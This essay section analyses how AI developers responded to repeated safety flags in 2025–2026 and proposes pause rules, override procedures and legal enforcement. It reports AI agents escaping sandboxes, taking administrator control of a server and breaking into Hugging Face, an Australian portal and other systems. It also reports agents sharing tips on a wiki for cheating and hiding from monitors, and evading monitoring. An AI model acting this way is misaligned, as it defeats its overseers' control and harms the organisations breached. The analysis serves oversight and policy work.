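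Both assessments also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Graders who value transparency might give the new version credit for its Risk Reports and provisions for external review. Those who value fixed consequences would probably mark it down because its promise to delay depends on competitors. The overall score could therefore stay the same even if the policy became much less useful as a pre-committed rule. Graders could avoid this problem by asking developers how many unexplained flags, and of what kind, there must be before someone is required to consider them together.

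## How repeated warnings were handled in practice

Developers have had to respond to warnings without a written rule for counting them. Since 2025, they have added safeguards several times because they were unsure what a model could do. They were much slower to act on flags about what their agents were already doing, partly because people who saw one flag often did not know about the others.

### Safeguards adopted in doubt

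In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Anthropic warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 protection. In one trial of Claude Opus 4 that spring, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic put acceptable risk at up to 2.8 times and significant additional risk at 5 times or more. The result was slightly below the 2.8 threshold, but both scores had wide margins of error.

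Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protection, which included classifiers that block dangerous biology requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, but it did not claim that the model had crossed it. Under a rule that counted only scores above a cut-off, this trial would not have raised a flag. Anthropic applied the safeguards because of the default in its policy. However, the protection was ready by the release date, so the case is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a precaution meant a long delay.

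OpenAI's doubt about Astra disrupted its work more. Early in August 2026, internal tests indicated a large advance in the model's coding and cyber abilities, and on 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It immediately tightened security and monitoring, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and said it would have government agencies and outside organisations test the model. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but in its own post that day, OpenAI said only that it might be.

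OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had checked an obvious reason the warning might be a false positive. Astra had a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

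It is less reassuring that OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. It said that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and its framework allows development to continue under adequate safeguards. Still, the 25 days between the doubt and the designation did little to weaken the precaution, because OpenAI had imposed its controls at the start, without waiting for an answer.

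### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's AI research threshold, then defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the model did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer help rule out that it had this ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could make the model able to replace such a researcher within three months, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

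Anthropic acknowledged that this finding had become harder and more subjective to make. With Claude Opus 4, ambiguous tests had led the company to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. By Claude Opus 4.6, the tests were no longer informative, but Anthropic accepted its employees' opinion as sufficient evidence that the model had not crossed it. The policy did not specify how many of the 16 respondents would have had to disagree to change the result. The respondents knew the work better than any outsider, but their employer's release depended on the answer, and they probably shared many of the same experiences with the model.

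Anthropic did respond to the doubt in another way, by writing a *sabotage risk report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports for later frontier models when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They examine whether a model could misuse its access, for instance by tampering with research or inserting flaws into code, and whether anyone would notice. The report on Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

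If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, its policy would have required ASL-3 security and an argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The model already had that security, and the sabotage report supplied much of the argument. Anthropic therefore took most of the precautions without conceding that its policy required them. That is far better than ignoring the doubt about the threshold, but because the precautions were voluntary, outsiders could not count on them for the next model.

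### Repeated alerts at Google

According to Google DeepMind's own safety reports, three of its models passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks: Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Each time, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. After the first alert, it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

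Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's original set of cyber tests. On a newer and harder set, it completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. Google could therefore use a test that might have come out differently to explain why the alert did not mean the model was at the critical level.

A rule triggered by the third alert would have been a mistake here. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold, a more capable successor was almost certain to pass it too, whether or not it was near the critical level, so the later alerts added little evidence. The results on the harder set were informative, and a rule for capability flags of this kind should depend on them. The rule would need to fix in advance how many of the 13 challenges a model must solve for Google to treat the critical level as reached. Otherwise Google can respond to each success by writing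 a harder test.

Google was more cautious about biology. In August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards because the model had reached an early alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

The flags at OpenAI in 2026 concerned behaviour and ended with agents breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains the dates.

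| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on a shared server for software packages | The report records no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet from environments meant to prevent it | Around this time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server during a cyber test | An alert on 27 June led responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
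| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the administrator access, took the server offline and closed the known routes; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | No alert until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July; OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests and, on 20 July, to connect its agents with the attack |

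On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI treated the problem as a security flaw, repairing the server and telling the supplier about the vulnerability. The problem was partly a security flaw, but that explained only how the agents had got out. The agents that resumed work on 7 July still tended to look for ways around their restrictions, and they found one within about a day.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had allowed evaluations to continue after the events of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. This criticism is slightly unfair because the July response interrupted the tests for two days. He also objected that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They therefore could not investigate the message boards in May or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after the break-in.

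OpenAI eventually said that a rare combination of events had produced the behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the cyber test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also worked unusually long on each task and picked up goals from one another's messages. The figures support this account of what triggered the behaviour. The idea that it was an outlier is less well supported, because OpenAI's own review found that both probing of forbidden systems and serious unauthorised communication had increased during training.

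On 26 August OpenAI published the technical report and a shorter post about the incident. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post that these signals "should have" done so.

OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the connection. By 23 July it had shut down work with the family of models involved, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 28 July that the attack had forced the company to pause training. This was the two-week pause that OpenAI described in August. Forlini reported that the company had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

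### Incidents that came to light later

The dates on which companies learned of other incidents are harder to establish than the dates of the incidents themselves.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used a German programming wiki as a message board | About two months, including part of June | Disputed | Early September, from a press report |
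| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health services portal and opened private files | 18 June | 11 August | The Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September |
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | By late July | Late July |

In the Australian case, Mediafax reports that OpenAI found the incident 54 days after it happened, during a review of its models' activity, and took another 30 days to inform the government. Australian authorities said the agent had not obtained personal data.

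How OpenAI handled the wiki incident is less clear. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes research that attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which shared tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the incident, and confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. It called the incident an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. Under a rule that counts flags, that similarity would instead be a reason to count the incident, because the count is meant to record repeats of known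 problems.

On the US government sites, agents found access keys at the Department of Education and used them to collect data that turned out to be public. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that other agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The harm seems to have been slight, so a severity scale based only on harm would have excluded these incidents, even though they were warnings that agents may not stay within their instructions.

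Anthropic had a similar problem. According to B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*, the company disclosed in late July that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April and attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

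Some cyber tests allow outside connections, so a connection is not always a warning sign. OpenAI described further incidents in tests run by other organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could find their own tools. Investigators can tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions in such a test only if someone wrote those permissions down beforehand.

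### Faster alerts in September

After the break-in, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. Business Today reports that it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the actual incident, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to their discovery.

The replay is encouraging but somewhat overstates how well the monitoring works. OpenAI had studied this incident closely and, for its retrospective reviews, had tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour involved, so success on the same recordings is weaker evidence than success on a new case. A replay also cannot show how people would have responded to the alert. When they received one on 27 June, they investigated it and let the run continue.

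In a new case on 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The alert came within 15 minutes, much faster than before, and a person soon began reviewing it. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, and almost three hours after the escape, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

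OpenAI looked further and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. Mediafax reports that the monitoring had not given all of them the expected severity rating. The 15-minute figure therefore applies to a flag that the system rated correctly, and the average over all such cases must have been worse.

OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. OpenAI decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and carried out more attacks on its own defences. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was a strong response to what OpenAI presented as a single incident. Condon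 instead connects the pause with the incidents involving government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier, on 25 September. Both the internet access and the government website incidents may have contributed to the pause.

A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. If the report is right, OpenAI withheld a finished model because of how it behaved rather than what it could do. OpenAI had not cancelled a release over any of the earlier behavioural flags.

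### Would a two-flag rule have stopped the break-in?

Suppose OpenAI had adopted a rule in the spring of 2026 to pause all training and evaluation with tools after a second serious flag, for the models involved. A serious flag is a confirmed case of an agent reaching a network or system it was not supposed to reach. The earlier example with invented figures called for a pause only after three flags, but it assumed that safeguards short of a pause were already preventing most of the harm. Here they were not, so two is a reasonable number.

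The result depends on what goes into the count.

| What OpenAI counts | First flag | Second flag | Compared with the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event, on the day it happened | 26 May | 18 June | 23 days before |
| Anything that someone at OpenAI noticed | Late May | 27 June | 14 days before |
| Only alerts that reached the incident responders | 27 June | 5 July | 6 days before |
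| The same alerts, with 27 June and 5 July treated as one episode | 27 June | 19 July | 8 days after |

The first row makes the rule look better than it should, because OpenAI did not know about the Australian portal until August and so could not have applied the rule to it before then. The warning count could even have reached two on 26 May, when agents in separate projects got onto the internet by different routes.

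Merging the alerts of 27 June and 5 July is quite defensible. The agents had taken control of the server on 26 June and kept using it until it failed, so the responders were seeing the same intrusion twice. With those alerts counted as one, the rule would have worked only if someone had added the sighting from late May. The badly protected server gave the agents an opportunity to escape, which they took, but it would not have made an agent that stayed where it should look as if it had escaped. The shared server is therefore not a shared artefact, and it does not give another reason to merge flags.

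A pause would also have had to last long enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI paused its cyber tests after 5 July, repaired what it had found and resumed two days later. A two-flag rule that allowed the tests to restart after the same repair would not have made a difference. The rule would have had to require evidence about the agents' behaviour as well as the server, or keep the tests offline until OpenAI had better monitoring.

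This analysis is partly circular, because anyone who defines a "serious flag" today knows which definitions would have caught the break-in. They have the same freedom to choose that Gelman and Loken found in analyses designed after the results were in. The series, like the *Challenger* record, is also well known because it ended badly, so we cannot tell from it how often a second flag leads to serious harm. We also cannot tell from the dates what the downsides of a pause in June would have been, or whether the agents would have found another way out after it.

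The later incidents suggest that such pauses would have been frequent. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, in a review that will take several months. Not all of these cases would be serious under the definition above, but if even a fraction were, a count by event date would have reached two again soon after every restart. With a count by recognition date, the result would depend on how old flags are treated. The Australian incident became a new flag on 11 August, during the slowdown in training, although it predated the break-in. If old flags count when the company discovers them, OpenAI would have had to resolve this one before restarting its large training run on 28 August. If the count begins again after each pause, OpenAI could have restarted without considering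 the incident.

The warning was available two weeks before the break-in, according to the count that best fits the evidence (the second row of the table). A rule could have forced a decision then only if the late May sighting and the 27 June alert had gone into a single record that someone was responsible for reading.

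## Changing, overriding and enforcing the rule

A two-flag rule could have helped OpenAI in June 2026 only if nobody had loosened or waived it by then and the company was still running tests that could raise a flag.

### How a rule stops working

As models improve, a test that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones can end up flagging nearly all of them. Suppose that after two years of progress the test in the running example flags 60% of rounds with a harmless model and 95% with a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio of a flag has fallen from 8 to about 1.6, so three flags now have a combined likelihood ratio of about 4, half that of a single flag when the test was new. A three-flag rule would now trigger safeguards for 22% of harmless models within three rounds. The developer would either keep holding back models for little reason or, more probably, learn to ignore the rule.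 Most of Anthropic's automated AI research tests had become too easy in this way by the time of Claude Opus 4.6.

A developer can also avoid flags by testing less. With 20 independent tests, a three-flag rule misses a dangerous model only 0.4% of the time. With ten tests it misses one 17% of the time, and with five, 68%. No AI developer is known to have cut its tests to avoid a flag. This would be hard to recognise, though, because testing is expensive and there are innocent reasons to do less of it.

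Other fields have better evidence. In "Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products" (1997), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that American law discouraged manufacturers from studying the long-term effects of their products, since victims could rarely win a case without such studies. The No Child Left Behind Act gave American states a reason to choose easier tests, because it penalised schools whose pupils fell short of "proficiency" but let each state choose its own test and pass mark. When the National Center for Education Statistics compared the states' pass marks with a national test, it found that 15 states had lowered at least one between 2005 and 2007, although some others had raised theirs.

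The third danger is that the developer amends the rule just as it is about to constrain it. Two of Anthropic's changes fit this pattern in their timing. It narrowed the scope of its ASL-3 security in May 2025, the month it first applied that standard, and it redefined its AI research threshold in July 2026, at about the time its models may have crossed it. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and the timing does not prove a motive. People tend to notice that a threshold is badly worded when they first have to apply it. Honest and self-serving amendments will therefore often be made at the same stage, so outsiders need something other than timing to tell them apart.

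### Amendments that apply only to later results

The simplest protection is to judge every result under the version of the rule in force when it came in. Anthropic could still have rewritten its threshold in July 2026, but it would have had to use the April wording to assess the evidence it already held. This prevents a developer from escaping a flag by redefining it, but still allows the developer to correct a bad rule. Amendments that make the rule stricter can take effect at once.

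The rule has to state that old flags still count after an amendment. Otherwise, a developer could amend the rule, rerun the test and claim that the new result replaces the old one. The drawback is that a flag from a test everyone now considers worthless also counts until someone clears it.

Companies have so far promised much less. OpenAI's *our principles* commits the company to transparency about when, how and why its operating principles change. This lets critics object to a change, but it doesn't prevent a developer from openly moving a threshold after a model crosses it.

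### Overrides with a name attached

Some flags will trigger a rule in circumstances its writers never imagined, and people are tempted to quietly break a rule that has no exceptions. An override procedure lets someone set the rule aside for one decision, in writing and under their own name. Before the *Challenger* accident, one NASA manager could keep granting waivers without the knowledge of the officials at the top. To avoid repeating this, an override should cover a single release, require approval from someone above the people whose schedule is at stake, and stay on a list that the board reads.

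*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be that their author has thought about the matter, because companies decide under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent justification that nobody at the company understands. It proposes that the decision-maker also write a *personal understanding statement*. In it, she claims to understand the decision, its framing, the system in its setting and the safety argument well enough to decide. She has to support this claim by showing that she can explain each of these, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise her view. She also says what she does not understand and whether that matters.

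For an overridden flag, prediction seems the most useful of these abilities. An executive who accepts that a faulty grader caused the flag could write down what she expects the repaired grader to return, and the team could compare her forecast with the result. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have not yet tried their tests of a decision-maker's understanding, so there is no evidence that the tests would catch an executive who has been well briefed without understanding the issue.

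The procedure takes up senior people's time. It may also make them too reluctant to override, since a bad override is easily traced to the person who signed it, while nobody records the sensible ones that a nervous executive declined to sign. Overriding can also become routine. A rule can limit this by counting overrides the way it counts flags and sending the third within a year to an outside reviewer.

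### Expiry dates and provisional safeguards

An expiry date forces a developer to re-examine a test before it becomes useless. The test might lapse after a year unless the developer shows that it still separates models known to be harmless from models known to be dangerous. Rechecking the test costs money, and replacing it interrupts the series of results, because flags from the old and new tests are hard to add together.

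How the rule treats an expired test matters more than when the test expires. If expired tests drop out of the count, a developer gains by letting its strictest tests lapse. The rule could instead count a missing or expired test as a flag, which would also remove the incentive to test less. But a developer would then have to keep replacing tests in fields where good ones are scarce, such as AI research, and might pay for a mediocre test to avoid an automatic flag. This is another reason to require the check against known cases.

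If provisional safeguards such as monitoring or restricted access start automatically when the flag arrives and last until the review ends, nobody gains by prolonging the review. Customers of a harmless model will face restrictions for a while, which is tolerable if the first safeguards are the least burdensome ones.

One version uses a presumption. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that defines its biological risk tier by reference to three real models: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers had all taken precautions because the models might have reached a dangerous level. Any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks is presumed to have reached the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, indicates otherwise. This makes clear who has the burden of proof and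 what kind of evidence would meet it. But if the original three models had not reached a dangerous level, later models with similar scores will be wrongly placed in the tier until someone pays for a trial.

### Decisions by an outside body

An outside body removes the most obvious weakness of all these designs, that the developer applies them to itself. METR's example includes such a body for one purpose. Before a model that can greatly accelerate AI research goes into internal use, both a governance board and a third-party organisation must approve the safety case. (METR does this kind of assessment, so it has some interest in the idea.)

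Giving an outside body the power to decide would cause delays, require qualified people, who are in short supply, and require companies to reveal secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the commitment excellent but thought it had not fully held up in practice, because companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. After METR had spent nearly three months inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The public could read METR's conclusion but could not check how METR reached it. An outside body with the power to decide could act on what it saw without having to persuade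 the public.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define *risk tiers* for each severe risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the current model has reached. The company must also state how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it has judged the risk acceptable.

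The Code therefore puts the general burden of proof on the developer, but it also lets the developer define the tiers. METR's draft, which draws mainly on the Code, shows how specific a tier could be. Its cyberattack tier begins when a model can succeed half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes, however, that the Code does not prescribe these definitions, and a signatory could choose much vaguer ones.

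California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. No one can enforce a three-flag rule promised only in a blog post, but if a developer wrote the rule into this framework, the state's attorney general could enforce it.

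This gives a company's lawyers a good reason to keep numbers out of the framework. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A company may have sensible reasons to separate legal duties from voluntary goals, but its strictest commitments could end up in the document that the state cannot enforce.

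SB 53 also does little to stop a developer from changing its rule after a flag. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute does not limit the change to later results. A developer could therefore raise a threshold after a flag and justify the change four weeks later. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the duty covers. The law requires developers to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but it exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers would therefore not have to report many of the flags discussed here to the state.

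New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which address a different weakness. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, recorded every flag and obtained the right signature for each override. If the developer has promised only that experts will consider the evidence as a whole, the auditor can check little beyond whether the experts met.

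None of these four texts sets the number of flags that must trigger a safeguard or specifies who has to show that a flag is a false positive. They could make such a rule enforceable once a developer had written one, but they do not require anyone to write it.

### What it costs to be bound alone

Developers can fairly object to writing a pre-committed rule because a company that pauses while its rivals carry on may lose customers, staff and influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches reports.

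The delay from false alarms depends heavily on the rule. Suppose a developer runs the 20 tests from the earlier example on each new model and pauses for six weeks whenever the rule requires it. With a three-flag rule, a harmless model triggers a pause 7.5% of the time, for an average delay of about three days per model. With a one-flag rule, the average is nearly four weeks. A well-designed rule may therefore cause much less delay than its opponents fear, provided that its false-positive rates are right and its flags are independent.

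A pause also does less good if rivals will soon offer the same dangerous ability, because holding back one model then prevents only part of the harm. In the earlier formula, two flags were enough when the harm a safeguard would prevent was five times the loss from a needless safeguard. If rivals would cause four fifths of that harm anyway, the safeguard would prevent harm equal to the loss, and the developer needs three flags.

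This reasoning applies to weapons and hacking skills that customers might misuse, but it is much weaker for flags about a developer's own agents. A pause at OpenAI would have prevented all the harm from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, whatever its competitors were doing. Developers could reasonably make their rules for dangerous capabilities depend on what rivals do and still keep their rules about their own systems' behaviour unconditional.

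OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This is one of the better published provisions because it sets the conditions for loosening the rule in advance, though OpenAI would still judge whether they had been met.

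Amodei argues that a developer that acts first can also get others to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is his account of his own company's influence. It has some support, because the promise to admit independent evaluators did spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, but that promise is much easier to copy than a promise to stop.

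### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026 both companies called for rules that would bind everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes two principles. The first is a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. This limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would first have to demonstrate monitorability, meaning that people can follow what the system is doing well enough to notice trouble. OpenAI wrote that its pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost", and it presented shared standards as a way to stop cautious companies from falling behind.

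OpenAI favours using *perplexity*, combined with other tests, to measure progress towards a threshold. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so a lower figure means better prediction. The figure comes from the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

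Perplexity is useful as a trigger because it is a single number that leaves reviewers little to reinterpret, but it is a poor guide to the flags that caused OpenAI so much trouble in 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and published Anthropic's own curve. But he stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could differ widely in how well they hack and how readily they leave their test environments. A limit on perplexity could slow the arrival of more capable models, but developers would still need a separate rule for what those models do.

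OpenAI's post gives no number for any threshold and names nobody to enforce the thresholds. The company acknowledges that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. The word "demonstrate" puts the burden of proof on developers at each threshold, but it leaves open who decides whether they have met that burden and whether a flag raised after a model passes a threshold would reopen the question.

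In his essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the authorities could block the release, training or internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

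The speed limit is the most interesting example of a pre-committed rule among the five. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. The wait applies whether or not a flag appears, so nobody can avoid it by explaining a flag away, and investigators have time to look into any flags. People could still argue over which models are "much more capable" and which work counts as safety research, which would be exempt. The pacing principle has a larger gap. An agency would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching safety improvements, but the essay proposes no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

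Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. It is trying a 14-day wait and has moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay is therefore evidence that the company will postpone training for the sake of safety, but it does not show how the company would respond to a flag. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

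Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify any of this, since only the company knows the original date, and it alone decides when the security work is good enough and what counts as safety research. It also argues that testing and waiting periods would most burden smaller companies trying to reach the frontier. The first objection seems right, though giving an embedded evaluator access to a log of which jobs used the new model would address most of it. The second applies to almost any safety rule. Amodei would exempt companies well behind the frontier, but that does not help a company that has nearly caught up.

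In October, Politico reported on an earlier draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. By Tech Trenches' account, only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt to a model, and it would have had to go to a federal judge and point to an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The burden of proof would have been on the government, and the default would have been to carry on. A long series of unexplained flags would probably not have met the standard, because each flag raises the probability of danger without showing that harm is imminent. The November essay appears to give regulators much more room, but until there is a bill, nobody can tell which standard Anthropic would support in practice.

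Other critics doubt that companies should write the rules at all. After Amodei published the first part of his essay in September, Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Amodei was currently winning the race he proposed to slow. Amodei himself now says that self-regulation is not a complete solution. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports and audits but worries that any company could satisfy the letter of such requirements without being constrained by them. A fixed trigger would add some constraint, because an auditor can check whether a company restricted access after its second unexplained flag much more easily than whether its risk report was thoughtful.

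Greg Casar, the member of Congress who had criticised OpenAI's response to its earlier flags, thinks that slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A ban would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping, at least among American companies. Regulators would still have to decide which systems were too powerful, using tests that return false positives, and developers would have strong reasons to dispute the results.
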